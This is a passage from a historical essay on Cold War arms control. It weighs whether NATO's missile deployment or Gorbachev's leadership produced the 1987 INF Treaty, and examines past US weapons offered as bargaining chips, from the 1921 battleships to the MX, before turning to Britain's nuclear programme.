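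Gorbachev agreed to give up the Oka missile without consulting Akhromeyev, his chief arms control negotiator, who joined the meeting only after the discussion had moved on. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". In late May a West German amateur pilot flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov. The generals' case for keeping the Oka was weaker than they admitted. Soviet files from that October put the range of a modified version at up to 600 kilometres, above the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold, and officials proposed not telling the Americans.

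In July 1987 the Soviet government offered to ban both medium-range and shorter-range missiles worldwide. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December, and it came into force on 1 June 1988.

### What each side gave up

The two governments agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, along with the launchers, and never to build more. They had eighteen months to destroy the shorter-range missiles and three years for the rest.

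Woolf writes that the Soviet Union destroyed approximately 1,750 missiles, but that figure is close to the number it declared before the signing, not the number it destroyed. The declared figures come from the data exchange annexed to the treaty, the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987). The Los Angeles Times' *Some Could Become Museum Pieces* reported the same Soviet total at the time. Gassert and colleagues give the numbers destroyed by the end of May 1991.

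| Missiles | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Declared on 1 November 1987: medium-range | 826 | 689 |
| Declared on 1 November 1987: shorter-range | 926 | 178 |
| **Total declared** | **1,752** | **867** |
| Destroyed by May 1991: medium-range | 889 | 677 |
| Destroyed by May 1991: shorter-range | 957 | 169 |
| **Total destroyed** | **1,846** | **846** |

The Soviet Union therefore scrapped more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The Soviet missiles included 654 SS-20s and 239 Okas. The Americans scrapped 234 Pershing IIs, 443 cruise missiles and older Pershings.

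An interim rule in the treaty text posted by the Federation of American Scientists barred each side from letting ballistic missiles make up a larger share of its remaining medium-range force than they had in November 1987, so the Americans could not scrap all their slow cruise missiles first and keep the faster Pershing IIs for as long as possible.

The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and it let both sides reuse the warheads from the missiles they destroyed. Critics pointed out at the time that the missiles it covered amounted to only 3 or 4 percent of the world's nuclear weapons.

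### Inspectors at the factory gate

Each government gave the other the coordinates and site diagrams of its missile bases. Inspectors could visit the bases, storage sites and repair centres to check this information, and watch the missiles being destroyed. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists five types of on-site inspection. Each side also used satellites and other national means of surveillance.

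The most intrusive arrangement was permanent monitoring at missile plants. American inspectors lived beside a plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one at Magna, Utah, to monitor what came out of the gates. The Moscow Times (2012) describes this as a 13-year mission. The cover photograph of *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) shows the American and Soviet team leaders signing the report on the last SS-20, which the Soviets destroyed at Kapustin Yar in May 1991.

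Before 1983 the Soviets had rejected intrusive inspection. In late March 1987 they proposed inspections at any time and place, which was more than the Americans were prepared to accept on their own territory. Fear of the Pershing II might explain why Moscow gave in to an American demand, but it does not easily explain why Moscow went beyond it.

### The argument that the missiles forced Moscow's hand

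Many Americans who worked on the negotiations, including several whom Cooper interviewed, believe that NATO's deployment was decisive. Ronald Lehman, who had served on the National Security Council staff, said that the Soviets began to get serious in 1985, "even before [Mikhail] Gorbachev took leadership", because they saw that they had not blocked the Pershings and that NATO was united. Elaine Bunn, a career official, called the deployments "absolutely essential". Reagan told the Senate that the treaty resulted largely from allied solidarity behind the 1979 decision. George H. W. Bush, his successor, said in 1992, "We said 'peace through strength,' and it worked."

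In Cooper's account, American missiles in Europe led Moscow to sign by reversing the advantage that the SS-20s had given it. The missiles could strike important targets in the Soviet Union, while the Soviets could reach the American mainland only with their long-range forces.

Some Soviet evidence supports him. At a meeting on 4 October 1986 to prepare for Reykjavik, Gorbachev described the Pershing II as "a gun pressed to our temple". In his memoirs he wrote that the treaty had removed a pistol from the Soviet Union's head, but this is weaker evidence because by then he was defending an agreement that many Russians thought had given away too much. Soviet officers also supported the core of the treaty because they saw the Pershing II as the weapon most likely to begin a nuclear war. American specialists doubted that it had the range and accuracy to destroy the Soviet leadership in a surprise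 attack, but nobody in Moscow believed them, and the missile's bargaining value depended on what the Soviets believed.

The dates support Cooper's argument less than he suggests. He is right that Moscow agreed to return to the talks two months before Gorbachev took power, so Gorbachev can't explain the return. But the Soviets gave up little by returning, and they gained a forum for attacking SDI. They changed their terms for a missile agreement only in 1986, after Gorbachev took power.

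Cooper also counts Soviet fear of SDI as part of the American leverage. That fear delayed the INF Treaty, whatever its effect on other negotiations. Gorbachev was ready at Reykjavik to remove every SS-20 from Europe, but he held back for another four months because he wanted limits on SDI in return. He let the treaty go ahead once SDI worried him less.

American officials had expected their missiles to win much smaller concessions, which is further reason to think that the missiles alone do not explain how much Moscow conceded. Thomas Graham, the senior representative of the US arms control agency at the talks, told Cooper that "we got far more than we ever expected". Some in the State Department had been sure that Moscow would never accept a global ban.

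NATO was still deploying its missiles in November 1987, according to the treaty data, although Cooper writes that it completed the deployment over the two years after November 1983. On 1 November 1987 the United States had 382 of the planned 572 missiles at its European bases, plus 47 spares. All 108 Pershing IIs were in place, but Belgium had only 16 of its 48 cruise missiles, not counting spares, and the Dutch base was empty. The Soviets were therefore trading for about 190 missiles that had not yet arrived as well as those that had.

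### The argument that it was Gorbachev

Woolf thinks the change of leadership mattered at least as much as the missiles, and perhaps more. Her strongest evidence is that the same deployment led the Soviets to walk out of the talks under Yuri Andropov, and she concludes that the missiles were unlikely to have been enough without a new leader in Moscow. Gorbachev wanted to transform the Soviet Union politically and economically, and arms control would ease the burden on the country as well as limit American forces.

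Cooper calls this argument "somewhat disingenuous". Besides pointing to the timing of the return to talks, he objects that the cost of the arms race may have helped bring Gorbachev to power and made him want better relations with Washington. That is possible, but he offers no direct evidence for it, and the cause would then be American military spending in general rather than the missiles in Europe.

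The three Soviet officials closest to the decisions mostly support Woolf. Lawrence Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, reports that Gorbachev, his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev and Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving ambassador in Washington, all denied that American military might had intimidated them. They had reason to deny it, since few officials like to say that a rival bullied them into a treaty. Dobrynin went further in his memoirs, writing that "Reagan's belligerence backfired" and that in the early 1980s it made the Soviet leadership dig in for a long confrontation.

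Chernyaev's diary is better evidence, because he wrote it at the time. On 18 January 1986 he noted that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to end the arms race at all costs, and was taking an apparent risk that he understood was not a real one, "because no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". That is hard to reconcile with the image of a gun pressed to the temple. Gorbachev may have thought an attack very unlikely and still wanted to remove a missile that could arrive within minutes. He also used different language for different listeners, and in October he needed his colleagues to accept large concessions.

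Soviet thinking had begun to change before Gorbachev. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that war plans for Europe made no sense once nuclear weapons were in use. The plans assumed that troops would advance 150 kilometres a day, but the studies found that they would not manage 50 and that radiation would kill most of them. By the mid-1970s the planners thought that a nuclear war would cancel out the Soviet advantage in conventional forces, but Communist Party doctrine required them to go on planning for victory. Some Soviet officers therefore had reason to give up nuclear missiles in Europe even before NATO had deployed any of its own, though their conclusions did not stop Moscow from building the SS-20. Gorbachev later turned the officers' private view into government policy.

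Gorbachev also went much further than his military leaders wanted. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) lists separating INF from the talks on strategic weapons and missile defense, and giving up the Oka missile, among the significant changes Moscow made to meet American demands. Akhromeyev, who had proposed removing medium-range missiles from Europe, strongly opposed losing the Oka, and party officials threatened critics in the armed forces with disciplinary action. A more cautious leader might have traded only the SS-20s for the Pershing IIs.

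### Money, protest and allies

Economic pressure explains Gorbachev's general policy better than it explains this treaty. Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that reviving the country meant freeing it from the burden of the arms race, but medium-range missiles were a small part of that burden. The Soviet Union had already paid for the SS-20s and Okas, and the Okas were expensive to destroy. The economy was also in trouble in 1983, when Moscow broke off the talks. Economic pressure did give Gorbachev a reason to seek better relations with Washington and a treaty on long-range weapons, and he signed the INF Treaty partly as a step towards both.

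The argument that the peace movement helped bring about the treaty rests mainly on its influence in Washington. *Negotiating Primacy*, an article on the talks about long-range weapons, reports that historians have credited pressure from antinuclear campaigners and a 1983 war scare with turning Reagan from confrontation to engagement. The article disputes that he changed course at all. Beth Fischer, who once argued that Reagan reversed his policy in 1983 and 1984, has since qualified that view. If he had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along, the protesters can't have converted him. They also failed to stop the missile deployment, and the Soviets made their concessions several years after the largest marches.

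European politics helped shape what Reagan offered. West Germany pressed for the zero option from the beginning. Britain supported it in public, although Oliver Barton finds, in the volume edited by Gassert and colleagues, that British officials privately hoped it would never happen. Once Reagan had publicly promised to cancel the missiles if Moscow gave up the SS-20s, Washington and its allies would have found it awkward to refuse when Gorbachev accepted. Two former Pentagon officials told Cooper that the United States insisted on extending the ban to Asia because Japan objected to an agreement that would have moved the SS-20s closer to it.

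Margaret Thatcher may have influenced Gorbachev directly. When she visited Moscow in March 1987, she told him that West Europeans felt threatened because of the size of the Soviet forces in Europe and memories of the invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. He was still repeating this to the Politburo on 8 May, according to *Anatoly Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session, 8 May 1987*. Savranskaya and Blanton think what she said helped him approach the Americans more boldly, though she spoke mainly about conventional forces.

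### What the missiles made possible

Cooper and Woolf often seem to disagree because they answer different questions. Cooper's evidence is mostly about whether a treaty was possible without NATO's missiles, while Woolf's is about whether the missiles caused the treaty.

A treaty like this one seems unlikely without the American missiles in Europe. Without a deployment, or a firm plan for one, the Americans would have had nothing equivalent to offer. Woolf herself notes that NATO governments thought Moscow was unlikely to give up the SS-20s unless it faced a similar threat. The Soviet General Staff's 1986 plan suggests they were right, since one of its main attractions was the removal of the Pershing II.

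The shorter-range missiles are the best reason to doubt that NATO needed to build as much as it did. The Soviet Union destroyed 957 of them, although in November 1987 the United States had none deployed and only 178 in storage. West Germany also had older Pershings, which Chancellor Helmut Kohl agreed to give up. Shultz had threatened to deploy an American equivalent of the Soviet Oka missile, and that prospect may have influenced Gorbachev. But the proposed programme had no money or sites, and Gorbachev agreed to give up the Oka in a single day over his generals' objections. He might also have given up some SS-20s if NATO had built less.

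The missiles alone did not bring about the treaty. They were in Europe for more than two years before the Soviet position changed much. By then the Soviets had good reason to think that NATO would finish its programme, but less reason to believe that the Americans would stop, because many officials and allies wanted to keep the weapons. Gorbachev's meetings with Reagan seem to have persuaded him that the president, at least, meant what he had offered in 1981.

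NATO could build the missiles and keep its offer of limits open, but it could not control whether the Soviet leader wanted to accept. The treaty came eight years after NATO decided to deploy the missiles. If Andropov or someone like him had still been in power in 1987, the same programme might well have led both sides to keep their missiles in place permanently.

### The end of the treaty

The treaty lasted 31 years, almost 28 of them after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. American officials first told Congress of their concern about a new Russian missile in 2011. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they raised it with Moscow in 2013, after it became clear that Russia was developing the missile for launch from the ground. In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty. Russia denied it and went on to deploy three battalions of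 the missile. President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, and gave formal notice on 1 February 2019. NATO supported the withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

By then the United States and Russia had less reason to keep the INF Treaty. It bound only them, while China and other countries were free to build missiles of the same range. Gassert and colleagues report that both Moscow and Washington felt constrained in how they could respond. Russia also complained that American missile defences in Eastern Europe broke the wider bargain that had ended the Cold War.

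The resident inspectors left about ten years before the Americans first raised concerns. They had been there to confirm that the old missiles were gone and that the two plants were not making more. Inspections could not remove the knowledge of how to make such missiles, and because the treaty exempted missiles launched from ships and aircraft, both countries could keep developing similar ones. A government that makes a concession in exchange for a halt gets a period without the weapon, which in this case was long. After that, if the American account is right, Russia only had to move a missile from sea to land, and the United States could build its own after giving six months' notice.

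## Four American programmes: two traded, two kept

The missiles that NATO agreed to in 1979 were eventually scrapped under a treaty, which is unusual for an American weapon that officials have offered to trade. *The bargaining chip theory*, a December 1982 opinion piece in the Christian Science Monitor, looked back at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) that Washington and Moscow held in the 1970s. Its writer, who had taken part in such negotiations, recalled that supporters of virtually every long-range weapon the Pentagon proposed had at some point called it a bargaining chip. The United States went on to deploy all of them in quantity except its missile defences. The writer was arguing against a new missile at the time, and this was an insider's impression rather than a count.

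The United States gave up the battleships it was building in 1921 and, half a century later, most of its planned missile defence. It kept the long-range cruise missile and the MX, a large land-based missile with ten warheads, although officials had defended both as bargaining chips.

### The battleships of 1921

On 12 November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap fifteen unfinished American warships. They belonged to a programme of sixteen battleships and battle cruisers, known together as capital ships, of which the United States had finished one. It had already spent more than $330 million on the other fifteen, according to the opening speeches, printed as Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). Some were over 80 percent complete. Hughes offered to scrap a number of older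 ships as well, if Britain and Japan made similar sacrifices and all three countries stopped building capital ships for ten years.

| Hughes's proposal (tons) | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ships to give up | 618,000 | 172,000 | 289,100 |
| Older ships to scrap | 227,740 | 411,375 | 159,828 |
| **Total given up** | **845,740** | **583,375** | **448,928** |
| Fleet kept at first | 500,650 | 604,450 | 299,700 |

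As old ships wore out, the three fleets would settle at 500,000, 500,000 and 300,000 tons, the ratio of 5:5:3.

Britain and Japan both stood to lose if the unfinished ships were completed. If all three countries had finished the new ships in the table, the United States would have had about 1.12 million tons of modern capital ships, Britain 776,000 and Japan 589,000. Britain, long the leading naval power, would have fallen to about 70 percent of American tonnage. Japan would have had 53 percent, less than the 60 percent Hughes was offering, although Japan also planned eight more ships.

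It is less clear that the Americans would have finished their programme. Hayes (1974), in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race*, argues that Congress was very unlikely to keep funding it at close to its wartime level. He thinks nobody gave up very much, because the British scrapped ships that new technology had made obsolete and Japan accepted a ceiling well above its 1922 strength. The conference documents contradict him on Japan, which had to give up seven new ships and ten older ones. He may be right about Congress, but a ship that is 80 percent complete needs little more money to finish. If the Americans did finish, neither Britain, which was short of money, nor Japan could have outbuilt them cheaply.

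The promise to stop was easy to believe because anyone could see a battleship being broken up, and a replacement would take years to build. Hughes had also dealt with those at home who might have stopped him. Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) describes how he consulted naval officers without letting them take control and kept his figures secret until the opening session. He also gave a part in the negotiations to Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who had led the Senate's opposition to the Treaty of Versailles.

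Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, accepted the plan in principle within days. The Spectator (1921) reported him as saying that Japan had never claimed a navy equal to Britain's or America's. Japanese naval officers had wanted 70 percent of American strength, however, and Japan got two things in return for accepting 60. It kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had wanted scrapped, and in exchange the Americans finished two of their fifteen ships and Britain built two new ones. The United States and Britain also agreed not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, and Japan accepted similar restrictions on some of its own islands. Without a strong base nearby, the larger American fleet would have found it hard to fight in Japanese waters. So the treaty depended on these concessions as well as on the unfinished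 ships.

Hughes had also proposed limits on cruisers and destroyers, at 450,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 for Japan, but the conference could not agree on them. France refused a low limit on submarines, and Britain then refused to limit the smaller ships it needed to hunt them. The treaty signed in February 1922 capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons, with guns of up to eight inches, but did not limit how many a country could build. The main navies began building cruisers of the maximum size. Talks in Geneva in 1927 broke down over cruisers, and the three countries did not agree on total cruiser tonnage until 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the 1922 treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936.

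In his speech Hughes had warned that one building programme inevitably leads to another. The cruiser race suggests that this can happen even when a treaty has ended the original race. Congress had approved the battleships in 1916, during the First World War, for the navy's own use, so Hughes was trading away a programme that had not been started as a bargaining chip.

### Safeguard and the treaty on missile defence

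The purpose of American missile defence kept changing. Officials first planned to shield the whole country from Soviet missiles, but this proved too difficult and expensive. In 1967 President Johnson's administration settled for a thin defence of cities against China. Two years later President Richard Nixon renamed the system Safeguard and redirected it to protect American missile and bomber bases. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of Paul Nitze, describes Safeguard's main purpose as giving American negotiators leverage in SALT. Nitze, who later led the INF talks, lobbied Congress for the system and then represented the Pentagon in SALT.

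In August 1969 the Senate voted on an amendment that would have denied money for Safeguard while paying for research on other defences. The senators split evenly, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote against the amendment. Safeguard's opponents tried again in 1970, and this time the administration argued that it needed the system as something to trade. According to Woolf, some members of Congress replied that research money would be enough to strengthen the negotiators' position. The side that won said that without a commitment to deploy, the United States would have nothing to exchange for limits on Soviet defences.

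The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned nationwide defences and allowed each country two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The Soviets kept theirs around Moscow. The Americans opened one beside missile silos in North Dakota and soon closed it because it wasn't worth the cost.

Cooper counts the treaty as a success for building while negotiating. Moscow refused to discuss limits on missile defence in 1967 but signed less than five years later, after the United States had begun a defence of its own. Gorbachev's rise, which came later, can't explain this treaty. Woolf doubts that Safeguard made the difference. Soviet leaders probably knew how little support it had in Congress, and they may themselves have doubted that missile defence was affordable or would work.

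The record of the talks shows that by late 1970 Moscow wanted a treaty on missile defence at least as much as Washington did. According to Huisken's *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (1980), the Soviets wanted to confine that November and December's session to missile defence, while the Americans insisted on limiting offensive weapons too. Moscow seems to have become less enthusiastic about its own defences by then, which fits Woolf's account, but fear of Safeguard would also have given it a reason to want a ban.

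A third possibility is that MIRVs, which the United States kept, did more than Safeguard to persuade the Soviets to accept the treaty. MIRVs are missiles with several warheads that can each hit a different target. The United States began deploying them in 1970, and the Soviets took five more years to match them. They could overwhelm a defence with a limited number of interceptors, which made missile defence a poorer investment for both countries. Cooper himself credits MIRVs alongside Safeguard.

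The tied Senate vote affected two of the four tests in opposite directions. It gave the Soviets reason to doubt that the Americans would finish Safeguard, but it also made it easy to believe that they would stop, since half the Senate wanted to stop without getting anything in return. In the terms of the worked example, both probabilities were low. That can still be enough for a deal if the rival is giving up something it doesn't much want, as Moscow may have been doing in 1972.

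Nitze had hoped to trade limits on Safeguard for cuts in the SS-9, a very large Soviet missile that he thought could destroy American missiles in their silos. He also wanted to negotiate limits and reductions together, because he expected Congress to stop paying for Safeguard after a first agreement, leaving nothing to trade for a second. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, settled instead for the ABM Treaty and a five-year agreement that roughly froze offensive missiles. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 40 percent more long-range missiles on land and at sea than the United States. Nitze's fear about Congress was reasonable, but the treaty itself had given away most of Safeguard's bargaining value, since the system could no longer grow into anything that would worry Moscow.

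### The cruise missile

Within a month of the signing of the 1972 agreements, the Pentagon announced a new long-range nuclear cruise missile for submarines. The Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, wanted to show Moscow that the United States would match its build-up. His research director, John Foster, worried that Soviet air defences might become able to shoot down ballistic warheads. Huisken finds neither reason convincing, and also sees clear evidence of a bargaining motive. The Soviets had refused to discuss their naval cruise missiles in SALT, and American officials concluded that Moscow would have no reason to discuss them until the United States had something comparable.

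The new missile turned out to be much better than anything the Soviets had. It was about six metres long, flew below 60 metres and appeared no larger than a seagull on radar. It periodically measured the height of the ground beneath it, compared the readings with a stored map and corrected its course. This allowed it to land within about 100 metres of its target after flying more than 2,000 miles.

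At first the Soviets seem to have treated the missile as a bargaining chip and ignored it. In May 1974 the Soviet military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* wrote that the American plans were "by no means just talk". Huisken tentatively suggests that the Soviets began to take the military threat seriously around then. By early 1975 they were clearly worried about it. They may also have feared that West Germany would acquire its own long-range cruise missiles.

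The United States could have got the most for the missile at this point. American officials still hadn't decided what it was for, which made it easy to give up. But they were becoming attached to it for the same reasons that the Soviets feared it. In December 1974 the Pentagon considered cancelling the Air Force's air-launched version and adapting the Navy's missile instead. It kept both, partly because the two designs had to fit different launchers and partly because having two visible programmes would help in SALT. Without the bargaining argument, the Pentagon might have cancelled the air-launched version as a duplicate.

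The negotiators came close to limiting the cruise missile. In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, met at Vladivostok and agreed that each side could have up to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, including 1,320 missiles with MIRVs. They also agreed to count bomber-launched missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres. The Soviets understood this to include cruise missiles, but the Americans said it covered only ballistic ones. Huisken thinks the Soviets were right, because the air-launched cruise missile was the only new long-range bomber weapon under development and the two sides had discussed it. He believes Soviet resentment over the episode was a major reason for the long delay before the second SALT treaty.

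From 1975 NATO governments became interested in the cruise missile as a counter to Soviet forces in Europe, and American negotiators had less and less freedom to limit it. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber and decided to put large numbers of cruise missiles on older bombers. The SALT II treaty of 1979 included a protocol that barred deployment of ground- and sea-launched versions with ranges above 600 kilometres for only two years, and the United States never ratified the treaty. By 1982 it planned to buy more than 8,500 long-range cruise missiles. Under the INF Treaty it eventually traded the ground-launched version deployed in Europe, but it kept the air- and sea-launched ones.

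The missile did better than Safeguard on the first two tests, since it threatened something the Soviets valued and they came to expect the Americans to finish it. But they had little reason to think the Americans would stop. On the fourth test, American officials estimated that defending against the missile would cost the Soviets $6–7 billion a year for a decade. Huisken thinks this estimate is too high, because the Soviets were already building many of the same defences against bombers.

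The Soviets could also build cruise missiles themselves. In February 1979 American officials revealed that the Soviets had tested an air-launched cruise missile with a range of about 750 miles, and Huisken infers that by 1975 or 1976 the Soviets had committed to developing new ones. He thinks American officials had probably assessed what the balance would be once both sides had such weapons, but he finds no evidence that this assessment influenced their decisions. The United States had been cutting its air defences because the Soviet bomber threat was small.

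### The MX missile

The MX was meant to match the heavy Soviet missiles that Nitze had worried about. Planners wanted to hide or move the missiles so that a Soviet first strike couldn't destroy them, but every scheme was expensive or of doubtful value, and by the early 1980s Congress was losing patience. In 1983 a commission appointed by President Reagan and chaired by Brent Scowcroft recommended putting them in fixed silos anyway, while recognising that vulnerable missiles could make a crisis more dangerous. It argued, among other things, that the MX could serve as a bargaining chip to win reductions in Soviet heavy missiles. Reagan made the same case that May in a Washington Post article, "The MX: A Key to Arms Reduction".

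The former negotiator writing in the Christian Science Monitor called the bargaining-chip label the surest sign of a weapon in trouble, and quoted a House member who said it was "the only decent argument the administration has" for the MX. The writer noted that the two sides could have banned new land-based missiles with MIRVs in SALT II, but the Carter administration declined. The writer doubted that the Reagan administration would be more willing to give up the MX once Congress had paid for it.

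That was a good prediction. Woolf finds no evidence that the Reagan administration ever planned to cancel the missile. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, allowed the United States to keep it. The treaty also required the Soviets to halve the warheads on their heaviest missiles, the SS-18s. The Scowcroft commission had hoped to win this concession with the MX, and the Americans got it without giving up the MX.

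A supporter of building for leverage could say that the MX worked as pressure even though nobody traded it. Cooper goes further and argues that START led Washington to curtail MX production and cancel both a rail-based version and the smaller, mobile Midgetman missile, because the treaty closed the gap these weapons were meant to close. The dates fit only part of this. Congress had limited the MX force to 50 missiles in 1985, six years before START, because it disliked the basing plan. President George H. W. Bush cancelled the rail version two months after signing the treaty, following a failed coup in the Soviet Union, and cancelled Midgetman a few months later, after the Soviet Union had broken up. Those events were reason enough to cancel new missiles even without START.

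The timing of the talks is also hard to reconcile with a simple account in which the build-up produced START. Woolf points out that they made no progress while Reagan's military budgets were rising, and began to move in 1986, when the increases had stalled. The talks took nine years. She thinks the new American weapons may have slowed the final stage, because negotiators had to agree how to count each one.

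The United States did trade the MX in 1993, in START II. Both countries agreed to give up land-based missiles with more than one warhead, including the American MX and the Russian SS-18. By then the Pentagon had largely lost interest in the MX, and Russia was too poor to maintain its old forces. The treaty never came into force. Russia abandoned it in 2002, after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, and kept its SS-18s. The United States still retired its last MX in 2005.

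In 1983 the MX failed the third test, because the Soviets had no reason to think the Americans would give it up, and it did poorly on the others. Its ten accurate warheads threatened Soviet silos, but the Soviets could plausibly have destroyed an MX in its own silo with a missile they already had. They could also see that Congress might cancel the MX. There is little sign that the missile influenced the Soviets while Washington was calling it a bargaining chip, though they may not have ignored it.

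### Why governments keep their chips

Hayes offers a general explanation for why these weapons survive. No sensible rival gives up something valuable for an empty threat, so a government that wants to trade a weapon has to act as if it means to keep it. It funds each stage of development, tests the weapon and argues publicly that the country needs it. Money and careers become tied to the programme, and some politicians and scholars become convinced that the weapon is important. Hayes thinks this is how the two sides lost the chance to ban MIRVs. The Americans kept the programme moving during the first SALT talks, and once they had tested MIRVs the Soviets would not accept a ban, because satellites could detect tests but could not count the warheads inside a missile.

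By the end of the 1970s, two cruise missile designs were competing for the air-launched contract, and three branches of the nuclear forces had plans for some version of the weapon. Allied governments wanted it too. Safeguard had much less support of this kind. It had many technical critics, its purpose kept changing, and half the Senate would have been happy to see it cancelled. Hughes kept the navy from blocking him, even though it had to give up thirteen of its new capital ships.

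The other reason is that an American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and one way to win over sceptics is to promise new weapons that the treaty allows. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) gives an early example. While asking the Senate to approve the 1963 ban on nuclear tests above ground, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that the treaty could increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground. He privately told the West German chancellor that both countries should go on expanding their forces. Cameron thinks that such weapons reassured nervous allies as well as hawks at home, and helped persuade those allies not to build nuclear weapons of their own. On this view the new weapons were a concession made to get the agreement, and trading them away in the next one would have been self-defeating. Laird's requests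 after SALT, to speed up a new submarine missile and start the cruise missile, fit this pattern.

### Equality and bargaining chips

Many Americans disliked the Soviet lead in missile numbers, and when Congress approved the 1972 freeze on offensive missiles, it added a demand that future agreements give the United States and the Soviet Union equal levels of intercontinental forces. After an unsuccessful summit in Moscow in 1974, Hayes argued that this demand and the use of bargaining chips were each harmless alone but together were enough to prevent reductions.

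His argument assumes two rivals that start out roughly equal and each insist on ending up equal. If one builds a new weapon to trade, the other can't give up an existing weapon for it without falling behind, so it has to build a bargaining chip of its own. The negotiators then trade away both chips, and each side keeps the forces it started with. If anyone makes a mistake, the talks fail, or the agreement leaves out even a few of the chips, both sides end up with more weapons than before. Governments also talk up old weapons to raise their trading value, and then struggle to scrap weapons they have called indispensable.

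The SALT talks of the 1970s fit this description well. The 1974 protocol to the ABM Treaty cut each side from two sites to one, but neither country had planned to build the second. At Vladivostok the two leaders set equal ceilings higher than the 2,000 missiles and bombers and 1,000 missiles with MIRVs that Kissinger had proposed a month earlier. The two sides also disagreed about what equality meant. The Americans wanted to compare the weight that missiles could carry, in which the Soviets led, while the Soviets wanted to count American aircraft based in Europe and British and French nuclear weapons. With so many things to compare, almost any new weapon could seem to create a gap that needed filling. Later versions of SALT II allowed each side 1,320 MIRVed launchers, of which only 1,200 could be ballistic missiles. Huisken thinks this virtually guaranteed that the Soviets would modernise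 their bombers and eventually arm them with cruise missiles.

But Hayes was wrong to say that the combination is sufficient to prevent reductions. In the INF negotiations, the United States demanded equality, built missiles partly to bargain with, and got a treaty that removed a whole class of weapons. START also set equal limits and required deep cuts, after a build-up that the Reagan administration had justified as leverage. At the Washington naval conference in 1921, Hughes demanded parity with Britain and offered a very large chip, and three navies scrapped ships.

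Hayes's argument depends on the rivals starting out equal and on the chip having no value of its own. In the INF talks the Soviets started well ahead, so equality at zero required them to make larger cuts. They also wanted the American missiles removed badly enough to give up real weapons. A limit of zero also avoids disputes about how to count weapons. His argument is strongest when both sides have large, varied forces and neither greatly fears the other's new weapon.

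Hayes would have preferred the United States to announce modest cuts of its own, such as retiring old B-52 bombers or withdrawing some nuclear weapons from Europe, and publicly challenge the Soviets to match them. He thought this would build momentum towards lower levels, whereas bargaining chips build momentum towards more weapons. Cooper objects that such first moves give away things the rival might have made concessions to get. Bush tried something like Hayes's approach in September 1991, when he announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and, in the same speech, cancelled the rail-based MX. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, though he had long wanted such reductions and the Soviet Union was less than three months from dissolution.

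## Britain and France: nuclear arsenals kept out of the bargain

The battleships, Safeguard, the cruise missile and the MX all belonged to a country that its rivals had to take seriously. A middle power considering a frontier AI programme is closer to the position of Britain and France in the Cold War. Each paid for its own nuclear weapons while relying on a much stronger ally, and the superpowers argued over both arsenals. Both governments gained a good deal from their weapons, but very little of that gain came as limits on the United States or the Soviet Union.

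### Britain's hydrogen bomb and the 1958 agreement

Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, and two years later Winston Churchill decided that it should develop a hydrogen bomb. The first successful one exploded over Christmas Island in the Pacific on 8 November 1957, with a yield of 1.8 megatons, according to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*. Britain held its last independent test in 1958.

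By then Britain had American help. On 2 July 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower's administration obtained a change in the law that let it give allies non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons and some information about them. The next day it signed an agreement with Britain covering detailed weapon information, non-nuclear parts and certain weapon materials. According to an American history posted by the human rights group ICAAD, Washington signed narrower agreements with Canada, France, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey within a year.

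None of those six had tested a bomb, which suggests that Britain got better terms because it had tested one. But the Americans began sharing for other reasons. Eisenhower already thought that the post-war law restricting it had been a mistake, and his administration wanted closer ties with its allies while it explored a test ban with Moscow.

The agreement also made Britain more dependent on American decisions. In December 1962 the two governments met to discuss Skybolt, an American air-launched missile that Britain was counting on but the United States was about to cancel. According to the National Security Archive record (1962), Prime Minister Harold Macmillan said that the main allies saw Britain and the United States as "a kind of founder company". Britain got Polaris submarine missiles instead, and later arranged to buy their successor, Trident.

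### The test ban talks

Having the bomb also brought Britain into the superpowers' talks on a test ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes Eisenhower's offer in August 1958 to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The three governments began negotiating in Geneva that October. A country with no tests to suspend could not have played this part, but testing did not guarantee a place in the talks, and France stayed out even after exploding its first bomb in 1960. Britain was probably readier to stop because it had just finished its hydrogen bomb and could now draw on American work under the 1958 agreement with the United States.

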